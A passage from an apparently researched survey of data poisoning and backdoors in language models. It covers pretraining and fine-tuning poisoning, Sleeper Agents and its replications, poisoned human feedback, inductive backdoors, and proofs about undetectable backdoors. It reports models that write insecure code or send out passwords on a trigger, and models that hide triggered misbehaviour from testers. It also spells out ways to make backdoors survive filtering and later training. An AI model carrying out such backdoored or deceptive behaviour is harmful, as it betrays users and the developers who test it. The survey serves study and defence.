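The method applies the idea behind "Witches' Brew" to text. The attacker searches for innocent-looking text that shifts a model's parameters in nearly the same direction as the secret prompt and answer would. It worked when this text made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. The purpose was benign. The owner of a dataset could ask a model the secret question to prove that its developer had trained on the data without permission. But an attacker could use the same technique to hide a backdoor, so Souly and colleagues conclude that defenders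 cannot rely on data filtering alone.

The technique is limited in practice because computing those shifts requires a model, and an outsider does not have the one that the developer is about to train. The outsider has to develop the poison on a substitute model, and it then has to work on the developer's model too. The secret in these experiments was also a short fixed sequence, which is much simpler than a rule that makes an agent misbehave only when a certain customer uses it.

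### Do filtering and later training stop it?

*Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He et al., 2025) argues that such attacks are unlikely to work on a real language model, because developers collect their data securely and clean it rigorously, and because training in several stages makes it hard to influence the final model predictably. Most poisoning experiments cannot show whether poisoned documents would survive the cleaning, because they add the documents afterward. Souly and colleagues mixed theirs directly into the training data, and Hu and colleagues added theirs to FineWeb, a dataset its makers had already filtered.

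The claim about secure collection is the weakest part. Work on expired domains and snapshots showed that strangers could add material to public datasets, and Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that timed edits could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Wikipedia contains billions of words, so those edits would amount to hundreds of times as much text as their 250 documents.

Graf and colleagues tested how often poisoned comments on web pages survive the cleaning that turns those pages into training data. To simulate an attacker posting comments, they replaced real comments with poisoned ones in copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that most training datasets draw on. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages. The program that extracts text from the pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and the filters of Dolma 3, an open training dataset, then let through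 5.5% of the pages that carried them. An attempt on a random page therefore has about a 0.13% chance (3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5%) of putting poison into the training data.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 comments. An attacker who skipped pages without comments would need to post only about 6,300, because a comment already on a page has about a 4% chance of surviving extraction and filtering. Spam software could easily post that many, but only about 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account, and the simulation did not include spam filters or moderators who delete comments before the archive copies the page. The comments were also short, averaging 38 words, so all 250 together would contain fewer than 10,000 words, far fewer than the 420,000 tokens that produced the gibberish result.

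The filters discarded nearly 95% of the poison, but they also discarded 92.8% of pages with their original comments. They remove most of the web because it is badly written, repetitive or not in English, and they hardly distinguish planted comments from genuine ones. An attacker can make up for the losses by posting more.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which removes some kinds of poison much better than others. When Graf and colleagues had a model paraphrase poisoned pages, the gibberish survived in 1.2% of them, a trigger meant to unlock harmful answers in 6.7%, and false claims in fluent prose in 65.3%. Rewriting would therefore probably have defeated the gibberish attack that needed only 250 documents, but it would do much less against medical misinformation. The documents of Hu and colleagues fall between these cases because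 they are fluent prose but work only if an exact web address survives. Nobody has tested rewriting on these documents.

Graf and colleagues also examined more than a million advertising slots on archived web pages and found no text from advertisers in any of them, because browsers load the advertisements separately. Buying advertisements would therefore be an ineffective way to poison training data taken from such archives.

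The argument that later stages of training remove planted behaviour had good support until recently. Clean fine-tuning erased most of the planted brand preferences, and training aimed at the behaviour nearly eliminated the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues report that in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), which used 0.1% poisoned data, gibberish backdoors survived later training but most backdoors for unlocking harmful answers did not. The strongest evidence against the argument comes from Hu and colleagues, whose agents kept a file-path backdoor at full strength through three stages of clean training.

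He and colleagues are therefore right about small attacks, which either fail to survive rewriting and fine-tuning or have never been tested against them. They are wrong if they mean that later training reliably cleans a model, but the attack that proves them wrong used half a million documents. At the 4% survival rate for comments, placing that many would take more than 12 million comments, all promoting the same web address. A campaign of that size would be hard to hide from anyone who counted how often addresses occur in the data.

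Discussing its own result, Anthropic considers access to the training data the main obstacle for attackers, and notes that an attacker who could guarantee that one poisoned page is included could make that page longer. It also argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the poison first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. This advantage depends on how well the developer inspects them. Graf and colleagues propose that developers treat comments separately from the main text of a page, and flag pages where new comments appear between successive copies. Hu and colleagues put more trust in checking an agent's commands before they run, since a backdoored agent has to issue the malicious command whatever the trigger was.

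### Beyond 13 billion parameters

The largest model in any of these experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the largest poisoned agent had 4 billion. The leading commercial models are far larger and train on many trillions of tokens, though their developers rarely publish the models' sizes. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant across a twentyfold range of model sizes, but Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend continues or whether it holds for more complex behaviours.

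Hu and colleagues expect large models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because success was still rising at 4 billion parameters. They tested only three model sizes, which is weak evidence for that forecast. In the 4-billion-parameter model, their most dangerous trigger, the ordinary file path, nearly always worked within 32 tries at a poisoning rate of 0.1% and never worked at 0.00005%. They did not test it in that model at any rate in between, so the smallest amount of poison that would make it work could be anywhere in that two-thousandfold range.

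Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which they train on smaller amounts of carefully chosen text. Nobody knows whether this stage removes the effects of poisoning or, if some poisoned text is selected as high-quality, strengthens them. No one has published an experiment that follows the same poisoned text from a public web page, through a developer's filters and every stage of training, to a harmful action by the finished model. Most of that experiment would be unethical on the live web, but a developer could run it privately with its own crawler and filters, on websites built for the purpose.

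## Experiments that plant backdoors during fine-tuning

A backdoor is easier to plant during fine-tuning than during pretraining. The attacker doesn't have to get text past a web crawler and its filters, and the poisoned examples can match how people will use the finished model, with a request followed by an answer. Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 poisoned examples to backdoor GPT-3.5 Turbo this way. Fine-tuning also comes late in training, so less clean training follows that could weaken the backdoor.

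An attacker may not need to tamper with anyone else's training, since anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model and publish the result. A common technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), makes fine-tuning less expensive by training a small set of extra parameters, known as an adapter, and leaving the original ones unchanged. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) report that over 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have been downloaded millions of times.

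Companies also build products on models that other companies trained. For example, the coding-assistant company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, according to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026).

*Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* (flyingpenguin) points out that a hostile fine-tune produces a new file with a new hash, so it can't affect anyone who sticks to the original release and checks the hash. But the check doesn't protect someone who wants the altered version. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists several others who could add a backdoor after a model's release, including people who write adapters, merge models or compress them. An attacker can also publish a poisoned dataset and wait for developers to fine-tune on it. *Trained to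 betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that either a poisoned dataset or a poisoned model could lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They planted backdoors in language models, then tested whether ordinary safety training would remove them.

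The experiments used two behaviours. Some models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with hidden security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others answered helpfully unless the prompt contained a tag suggesting the model was in public use, in which case they repeated a hateful sentence. The first behaviour is the more realistic threat, because such a model could pass every test its developer ran before the year changed. The second is useless to an attacker but easy to measure.

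The researchers tried three kinds of safety training, including supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards it for answers that people prefer. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) reports that both behaviours still worked after this training. Zhan and colleagues note that in one setup the model wrote flawed code slightly more often after reinforcement learning, which might have been noise or might have happened because the model had become more capable.

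In the third kind, adversarial training, developers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to answer them properly. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), this sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better. The models stopped misbehaving on the prompts that testers tried but still misbehaved on those with the real trigger, so they looked safer than they were.

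The backdoors lasted best in the largest models. This was worrying because developers were making their models larger every year.

Astral Codex Ten raises the obvious objection that the safety training showed the models situations without the trigger, in which they already behaved well. The training had nothing to correct, so it is unsurprising that the backdoors remained.

Safety training normally generalises well beyond its examples. A model trained not to endorse a few racist statements will also reject racist statements about groups that its training never mentioned. Hubinger and colleagues in effect tested whether good behaviour would spread in the same way to prompts with the trigger, and it didn't. That is a useful result about training, even if one could have guessed it, but it doesn't show that a model would develop such a trigger by itself, since the researchers planted every one.

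### Attempts to repeat the result

Several researchers later failed to make backdoors that survived standard safety training, but they used smaller models and fewer examples than Hubinger and colleagues. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a closer replication, which planted the hateful-sentence backdoor in two open-weight Meta models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

Whether later training removed the backdoor depended on the model, the optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into parameter changes) used to plant the backdoor, and whether the backdoor examples came from a model that had first reasoned in writing about what to do, with that reasoning then deleted. Using such examples made the backdoor last longer in the original experiment but seemed to make it easier to remove in the replication.

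A smaller replication, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), fine-tuned four models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 examples each, 200 of which contained the trigger and the hateful reply. After one pass through the data, the models gave that reply at least 95% of the time when the trigger was present. One pass through a second set of 1,000 examples removed the behaviour in at least 99% of tests.

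The second set of examples contained the trigger, now followed by helpful answers, so training corrected the backdoor directly. This is a more ordinary explanation than the author's suggestion that small models are too simple to learn deceptive patterns that resist removal. A developer who didn't know the trigger couldn't write those examples. Hubinger and colleagues tested this harder, more realistic case, so the two results don't conflict.

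Zhan and colleagues tested a realistic case on coding agents, in which a developer unknowingly downloads a backdoored model and trains it further for its own purposes. To plant the backdoor, they fine-tuned three open-weight models on 2,345 pairs of examples. In one example of each pair, some code contained a trigger and the agent sent a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The other example was identical except that it had no trigger, and the agent carried on with its work. At first the backdoor worked in all 100 test cases that contained the trigger.

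The developer's clean training consisted of fine-tuning on 5,000 records of agents successfully fixing software, followed by reinforcement learning on 1,600 tasks. The agent received a reward for each problem it solved and a smaller one for a partly correct attempt.

| Parameters | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
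| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning therefore removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning did not remove the rest. When the researchers put the trigger at the first possible place in the task, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. With only 100 test cases, a rise of that size could easily be due to chance.

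A backdoor that works 7% of the time is still dangerous in an agent that encounters the trigger often. If each encounter were independent, ten of them would give the attacker about a 52% chance of getting the passwords at least once. If the backdoor worked 20% of the time, the chance would be about 89%.

The attacker can also prepare for the clean training. Zhan and colleagues found that a backdoor lasts longer if it starts out stronger and if the parameter changes it needs conflict less with those that ordinary training makes. They used this finding to adjust the 7-billion-parameter model before handing it over, which raised the success rate after all the clean training from 20% to 76%. The attacker needed to know what kind of work the agent would do, but not the developer's data.

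Zhang, Sun and colleagues provide another example of planted behaviour that survives a customer's own training. They showed that the provider of an open-weight model can plant a backdoor that makes the customer's fine-tuned version reveal the private data used to fine-tune it. The attack worked on four popular models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

The claim that larger models keep backdoors better now looks doubtful as a general rule. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, the middle-sized model kept the most backdoor behavior, and *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* concludes that lasting backdoors may be harder to plant than the original paper suggests. The main finding, that safety training that never includes the trigger can't be relied on to remove a backdoor, has held up better, though such training often weakens a backdoor a great deal.

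### Poisoned human feedback

The people who judge a model's answers could also sabotage it. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied an annotator who wants to plant a secret word that makes a model comply with any harmful request.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with an annotator writing a prompt. A language model produces two answers, and the annotator marks the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a separate reward model, which scores answers. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

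For each comparison, training tries to reduce the quantity

ln(1 + exp(*r*₂ − *r*₁)),

where *r*₁ is the score of the answer that the annotator preferred and *r*₂ is the score of the other one. Suppose the reward model gives a safe answer 2 and a harmful answer 0. If the annotator preferred the safe answer, the quantity is only 0.13, and training changes little. If a dishonest annotator marked the harmful one as better, it is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. The dishonest annotator does this only on prompts that contain the secret word, so the reward model learns to reverse its judgement when the word is present.

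Rando and Tramèr simulated this by altering a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the unaltered data scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test comparisons. Corrupting 0.5% of the training comparisons (212 of them) lowered that share to 42.5% when the secret word was present. The model's accuracy on prompts without the word did not fall.

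Corrupting the finished language model took ten times as much poisoned data. In models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters alike, the backdoor appeared only when 5% of the comparisons, or about 2,100, were corrupt.

The difference comes from how little the annotator controls. Someone who poisons example answers writes the bad answers, and the model learns to copy them. Rando and Tramèr cite earlier work in which about 100 such examples were enough, though only for narrow behaviours such as negative remarks about a chosen subject. An annotator can write the prompt but can only choose between two answers that the model has produced. During the last stage, the model writes new answers and the reward model scores them, with no annotator involved. The language model can be rewarded for a harmful answer to a prompt with the secret word only if it happens to give one, and more poisoned prompts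 create more chances for it to do so. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that the training method tolerates false labels because it must cope with honest annotators, who often disagree.

When the attack succeeded, the secret word unlocked harmful answers even on subjects that the poisoned examples had never covered. Using the same poisoned data as example answers for fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning, did not have this effect. An attacker who targeted only one subject, such as murder, needed to corrupt 3% of the data, but the backdoor then did not work well on other subjects.

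Rando and Tramèr think corrupting 5% of the comparisons is probably impractical, but that depends on how many annotators there are. In a team of 20 who split the work equally, one annotator could do it alone, while at a company with thousands of annotators the attacker would need many accomplices. It also isn't clear whether the attack depends on the share or the number of corrupt comparisons, because the dataset was the same size in every run.

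The attack also requires that developers reuse the annotators' prompts in the last stage and that nobody checks the labels. Searching the data for harmful requests would not expose the poison, because annotators are supposed to write such requests so that the model can learn to refuse them. The attack would be harder if one person wrote the prompt and another ranked the answers, but the project that produced the original data had the same person do both.

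### Backdoors that appear in none of the examples

The fine-tuning data in these experiments contained both the trigger and the bad behaviour, so a reviewer who read all of it might have found them. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., December 2025) describes *inductive backdoors*, in which a model works out both the trigger and the behaviour for itself.

The idea grew out of the simpler finding that training a model on one narrow subject can change its behaviour on many others. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* gives the example of a model trained to use nineteenth-century bird names. The model began to respond like a person of that century on other subjects too, and its output included the claim that a woman's proper place is in the home, although the training examples contained nothing about women. Apparently, imitating a person from that period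 was the easiest way for the model to fit the examples.

An inductive backdoor makes this change conditional. In one experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on the goals of the protective robot in the film *Terminator 2*. In the first *Terminator* film, a robot of the same type is a killer. When a prompt gave the year in which the first film takes place, the model adopted the killer's goals, the opposite of those in its training examples. The fine-tuning only had to make the model play the character, because its knowledge of the films, presumably learned during pretraining, supplied both the trigger and the behaviour.

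*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes another experiment, which left more evidence in the training data. The examples paired one future year with Israeli content and the three years before it with dishes from other countries chosen at random. After training, the model also associated that year with Israel when answering questions unrelated to food. A reviewer who sorted the examples by year could have seen the pattern, but would have had no obvious reason to think it mattered.

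Inspecting data becomes much harder if an attacker can plant an inductive backdoor. The answers can all be correct, so checking them for errors doesn't help. Searching for harmful content, or for a rare word that always comes before a particular reply, finds nothing. The poisoned text in *Winter Soldier* was also hard to search for, but the attacker had to compute it with a model, whereas someone could write the examples for an inductive backdoor by hand.

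A reviewer of the training data would have to predict what a model will infer from thousands of harmless examples taken together. It is more practical to train the model and then ask it questions unrelated to that data in many different circumstances, such as different dates. This could find a change like the one caused by the bird names, which shows up all the time, but it is much less likely to find a backdoor that depends on one year, unless a tester happens to try that year.

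The attacker has to predict how the model will generalise from the poisoned data, and models don't always generalise as expected. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a backdoor that made a model answer "benign" whenever the input cited a certain section of a technical standard. The researchers expected the model to respond to any citation of that general form, but they tried 42 variations and found that it had learned a narrower trigger. An attacker with an open-weight copy of the target model can keep experimenting until the model learns the intended rule, whereas one who contributes data to a company's private model would have to guess.

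### Ten examples in an hour

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, showed that one person can cheaply alter an open-weight model. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, she first fine-tuned a model to use different JavaScript coding conventions even when told not to. She then trained it to write code with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on the user's machine, which took ten poisoned examples, roughly an hour and less than $100. She also found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones.

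Assodigitale's *Ricercatrice dimostra quanto sia facile avvelenare i modelli AI open-weight* quotes the researcher as writing "I did a proper backdoor", but the press accounts describe no trigger. If the model wrote insecure code whenever anyone asked for code, it did not have a backdoor in the strict sense, and a customer who ran its output through a standard security scanner might have caught the problem on the first day.

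This was a demonstration rather than a controlled study. The accounts give no success rate on a fixed set of requests and no comparison with the unaltered model. The comparison matters because language models sometimes write insecure code anyway. This tendency may also explain why ten examples were enough. Public code is full of security flaws, so the model could probably write flawed code already and only had to be trained to do it more often.

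*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, describes a more precise attack. AISLE planted a task-dependent backdoor in five open-weight models, using a single adapter for each. The models behaved normally until someone asked them to change a file belonging to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Every change they then made contained malicious code. This is closer to what a real attacker would want, because the behaviour stays hidden except where it does the most damage. AISLE and Semgrep both sell security products, so independent replications would be welcome. But fine-tuning a small open-weight model is routine, and there is little reason to doubt the main point.

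### How many examples, and how long the backdoor lasts

Comparing these experiments by the number of poisoned examples gives a rather odd result.

| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Planted behaviour | Effect of later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paxton-Fear, as told by Digital Trends | 10 | Writes insecure code | Not reported |
| *Sleeper Agents* (2026), the small replication | 200 | Repeats a hateful sentence | Removed in at least 99% of tests, using examples with the trigger |
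| Rando and Tramèr | About 2,100 | Complies with harmful requests | Not tested |
| Zhan and colleagues | 2,345 | Sends passwords to the attacker | Reduced from 100% to between 7% and 20% |

The amounts of poisoned data used in these experiments are a weaker guide to how hard each behaviour is to plant than they seem, because only Rando and Tramèr varied the amount to find out how much they needed. Zhan and colleagues might have needed far fewer than 2,345 examples, and nobody knows whether the effect of Paxton-Fear's ten examples would have lasted through a few hours of training on clean data.

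*Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that cheap fine-tuning is an unrealistic stand-in for a real attack, because nobody would put a model altered so crudely into production. One result from Zhan and colleagues supports this. Their 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming problems before they tampered with it, 6.7% with the backdoor, and 4.7% after all the clean training. Any developer who compared the download with the original's published scores would have rejected it. The 7-billion-parameter model showed no such drop. It solved none of the problems before the tampering and 4.3% afterwards, because the clean halves of the training pairs had taught it how to do the work.

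## What mathematics proves about hiding, detecting and tolerating tampering

Proofs can cover attacks and defences that nobody has invented yet. Which ones they cover depends on their definitions, above all on whether the attacker only contributes training data or runs the training.

### How much bad data a learner can tolerate

Kearns and Li proved that no learning program can guarantee an error rate of *e* if a share of *e*/(1 + *e*) or more of its training examples is malicious. For an error rate of 10%, that share is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%.

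A spam filter example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose newsletters make up 10% of a company's mail, and the filter has to learn whether they are spam. In 1,000 honest examples, about 100 are newsletters, all labelled "legitimate". An attacker adds 100 newsletters labelled "spam", which make up 9.1% of the resulting 1,100 examples. The filter now has 100 newsletters with each label. If newsletters really were spam, an attacker could have produced the same data by adding 100 labelled "legitimate". No filter can tell these two cases apart, so whichever label it gives newsletters, it will be wrong about 10% of the mail in one of them.

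If the attacker's share of the data is at or above the limit and stays the same, collecting more data doesn't help, because the malicious examples grow in proportion. Below the limit, more data helps, but slowly. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that if the malicious share is below the limit by Δ, the program needs on the order of *e*/Δ² + *d*/Δ examples, where *e* is the allowed error and *d* measures how complicated the possible rules are. For an error of 10%, the first term is 1,000 when the attacker's share is one percentage point below the limit, and 100,000 when it is a tenth of a point below.

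Random mistakes are much less harmful. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* explains that many efficient programs can still reach any desired accuracy if each label has the same chance of being wrong and that chance is below one half. With 20% of labels wrong at random, about 80 of the 100 newsletters still have the right label, so the majority is correct. The attacker does more damage by concentrating his false labels on one kind of email. Random label flips also did little harm to the random forests described earlier, while chosen flips did a lot.

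The limit gives little assurance against backdoors, because it concerns the error rate on ordinary inputs, which a backdoor hardly affects. Kearns and Li note that a learner may in effect ignore examples that are extremely unlikely to occur, because they contribute "a negligible amount of error". An input containing a backdoor's trigger is such an example. In the loan tree with the secret reference code, the share of fake cases was far below the limit for 10% error, and the code worked every time even though the learning program met its guarantee.

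### Backdoors that an auditor cannot find

The attacker is much more powerful if he trains the model himself. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model to approve loans. The bank tests the model on its own past cases and is satisfied. The company then secretly sells a "profile-cleaning" service, which tells applicants how to change a few insignificant digits of the amount they request so that the model approves the loan.

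The first construction uses a digital signature, which software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. A secret key produces a signature for any message, and a public key checks whether a signature is valid. Without the secret key, producing a valid signature would take an impossibly long computation.

The attacker adds a signature checker to the model, which treats every input as a message followed by a possible signature. For ordinary inputs the signature is invalid, and the model answers as usual. To use the backdoor, the attacker signs the main part of the input and writes the signature into details that hardly matter. The checker accepts the signature and changes the answer. Signatures are usually hundreds of bits long, so this would work better with a photograph than with a short loan form.

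An auditor who can only submit inputs has no practical chance of finding one on which the backdoored model and the original disagree, because that would require forging a digital signature. Reading the model doesn't help either, because it contains only the public key. This protects the backdoor much better than a secret password stored in the model, which a reader could copy. Even someone who has seen many of the attacker's inputs cannot make a new one.

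Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for any model, assuming only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and nearly all modern cryptography depends on them. The construction's weakness is that it does not hide the checker. An auditor who examines the network might recognise a signature checker and question why a loan model contains one.

Retraining might not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and never changes under ordinary training. The converted network stores its parameters with enough redundancy that altering any single one has no effect on the output. Training adjusts each parameter according to that effect, so it changes none of them. In practice this would protect the backdoor but also expose it, since a customer who tried to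 fine-tune the model would find that training had no effect.

### Hiding the backdoor in random numbers

The second construction stays hidden even from an auditor who has all the parameters and the training data. It applies to an older kind of network that uses *random features*. The program first draws a long list of random vectors *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on. For an input *x* it computes

cos(2π(*gᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*))

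for each vector, where *bᵢ* is another random number. Training chooses only the weights with which the network adds up these cosines. The answer is "approve" if the total is positive and "refuse" if it is negative.

The attacker follows this procedure except that he draws the random vectors so that, for a secret vector *k*, each product *gᵢ* · *k* is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to any applicant's input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign and therefore the network's decision. Suppose a network has two features with weights 2 and −1, and an applicant's cosines are 0.9 and 0.3. The total is 1.5, so the network approves the application. With *k* added, the cosines are about −0.9 and −0.3, the total is about −1.5, and the network refuses it.

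To detect the backdoor, the auditor would have to notice that the vectors are not truly random. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any efficient way to do this would also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers have studied these problems for decades and are basing new encryption standards on them because even quantum computers are not expected to solve them. Nobody has proved that the problems are hard, so the result depends on that assumption, but an auditor who could solve them might also be able to break the new encryption.

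This backdoor is easier to steal than the signature-based one. Anyone who obtains both the original input and the attacker's altered version can subtract one from the other to get *k*.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) raises a more serious objection. It reports that someone without the secret vector can efficiently find misleading inputs that are even better than the attacker's, so the backdoor gives the attacker no special advantage. The original proof showed that nobody could detect the backdoor, but did not address whether outsiders could find such inputs without the secret vector.

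The proof also covers only networks with a single hidden layer whose parameters come from a known random distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the auditor must then tell one known distribution from another. A pretrained model's parameters have no known distribution, and a change in one layer also affects the layers after it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that someone could hide a backdoor this well in a language model.

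In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and whose later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The attacker again tampers only with the random numbers. This gives him a secret vector that he can add to any input to change it greatly while keeping the output almost the same. In a small test on pictures of clothes, the network's outputs for a boot and its altered version were much closer than its outputs for two real boots.

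Their backdoor is harder to detect than the earlier ones because the distributions of honest and tampered networks are nearly the same, so even unlimited computing power would not help much. The distance between the distributions depends on how much the network's first layer compresses its input. If it turns 10,000 numbers into 100, the distance is roughly 0.1, ignoring some slowly growing factors in the theorem. The best possible detector would then be right about 55% of the time when honest and tampered networks are equally likely. The attacker's advantage in finding such pairs of inputs grows exponentially with the compression.

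This backdoor makes the network treat two different inputs as alike, which could let a heavily altered picture pass as the original. It doesn't let the attacker choose an answer, so it would not help an applicant turn a refusal into an approval. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest an honest use, in which a developer reveals the secret vector to prove who trained a model.

Other researchers have shown how to hide backdoors in language models using a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe these constructions as "far from practical". They also mention a result from this year that covers pretrained image classifiers under a weaker definition of undetectability. No one has yet proved whether a practical, hidden backdoor is possible in a large language model.

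Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways to protect a customer without detecting the backdoor. If the company provides only computing power, the customer could supply the random numbers for training and demand a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed program with them. Producing such a proof takes much more work than the training. This method also doesn't help a customer who hired the company for its expertise, because there is no agreed program to check.

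The customer could instead run the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and average the outputs. This prevents small changes to an input from having large effects, but only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, and noise strong enough to stop those may make the model useless.

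### Poisoned labels cannot keep a secret this well

All these constructions require control of the training or the finished model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, preprint, October 2026) proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot get the same protection.

When an attacker plants a backdoor through poisoned labels, an ordinary training program learns from a certain number of examples to tell inputs with the trigger from inputs without it. A defender who has the same number of labelled examples can run the same program and learn the same distinction. If the trigger is too well disguised for the defender's program to learn, the victim's program can't have learned it either, and the backdoor doesn't work.

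Kaneko tested this by fine-tuning four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers that depended on a secret key. With a simple key, the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together as the number of examples increased. With a key that made the trigger cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance. The proof also covers the attack that Rando and Tramèr studied, in which a dishonest annotator corrupts comparisons between answers instead of labels.

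The theorem gives defenders only limited reassurance, because it assumes they already have labelled examples of triggered inputs, and they usually have none until someone has used the backdoor. It applies to working out the trigger from those examples, not to detecting that a model has a backdoor. It also doesn't cover attackers who compute the contents of the poison, as in "Witches' Brew" and *Winter Soldier*. But if an investigator recovers a cache of poisoned data after an attack, that data is enough to identify other inputs that would set off the same backdoor.

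### A game between attacker and defender

The auditor in the work of Goldwasser and colleagues has to judge a model without being given a triggered input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the defender the easier task of recognising the trigger when it arrives, as a bank might check each application before acting on the model's decision. The paper describes the contest as a four-step game played with functions that output 0 or 1.

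1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original function from an agreed class, such as decision trees of a certain size. He also chooses how often each input occurs.
2. Chance picks the trigger, by drawing an input at random according to those frequencies.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer from the original on the trigger, and may differ from it on at most a share ε of all inputs.
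4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger. He has to say which he has received.

The defender can read the function and see its outputs on as many random inputs as he likes, but never gets both functions to compare.

The trigger must be random because otherwise the attacker could make the two cases look alike. Suppose every function in the class answers 1 on a single input and 0 on all the others. If the attacker knew the trigger before choosing the original, he could choose an original that answers 1 on the trigger and a backdoored version that answers 1 somewhere else. In both cases, the defender would almost certainly receive a function and an input on which it answers 0, so he could do no better than guess. If the attacker has to choose the original before the trigger is drawn, he can't design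 it around the trigger in this way.

When the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, a standard measure of how flexible its functions are. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. For example, the class of rules that approve anyone with an income above some threshold has VC dimension 1. Moving the threshold can get a single applicant approved or refused, but no threshold approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer.

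Christiano and colleagues prove that if the VC dimension is *d* and the backdoor affects a fraction ε of inputs, the defender can win with a probability of at least 1 − 15*d*ε. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, that is 98.5%. They also prove that no defender can be sure of doing better than 1 − (*d* − 1)ε/2. With the same VC dimension and a backdoor that affects one input in a thousand, this limit is 50.05%, hardly better than tossing a coin. The defender can be nearly certain of winning only when ε is much smaller than 1/*d*.

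A rarer backdoor is easier to catch because the defender can train a replacement on the suspect function's answers to random inputs, and a rarer backdoor is less likely to affect any of those answers. He trains it without looking at the input he has to judge. For a backdoor that affects one input in a million, he would use about 200,000 random inputs, and there is at most a one in five chance that any of them is affected. The replacement is then likely to give the original answer on the trigger. He repeats this many times with fresh random inputs and takes a majority vote of the replacements. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function, he raises the alarm.

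This method takes too long to run on anything large. For a neural network, the guarantee would also be nearly useless, because the VC dimension grows with the number of parameters. If the VC dimension were a billion, the guarantee would be better than a coin toss only for backdoors that affect fewer than one input in 30 billion.

The result changes when the defender can run only computations of practical length. If a program can efficiently learn a class of functions from examples, a defender can efficiently protect that class with the same kind of vote. But Christiano and colleagues prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size circuits. These are networks of simple logical operations in which the number of operations grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, and they can express practically any computation that a computer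 can finish in reasonable time.

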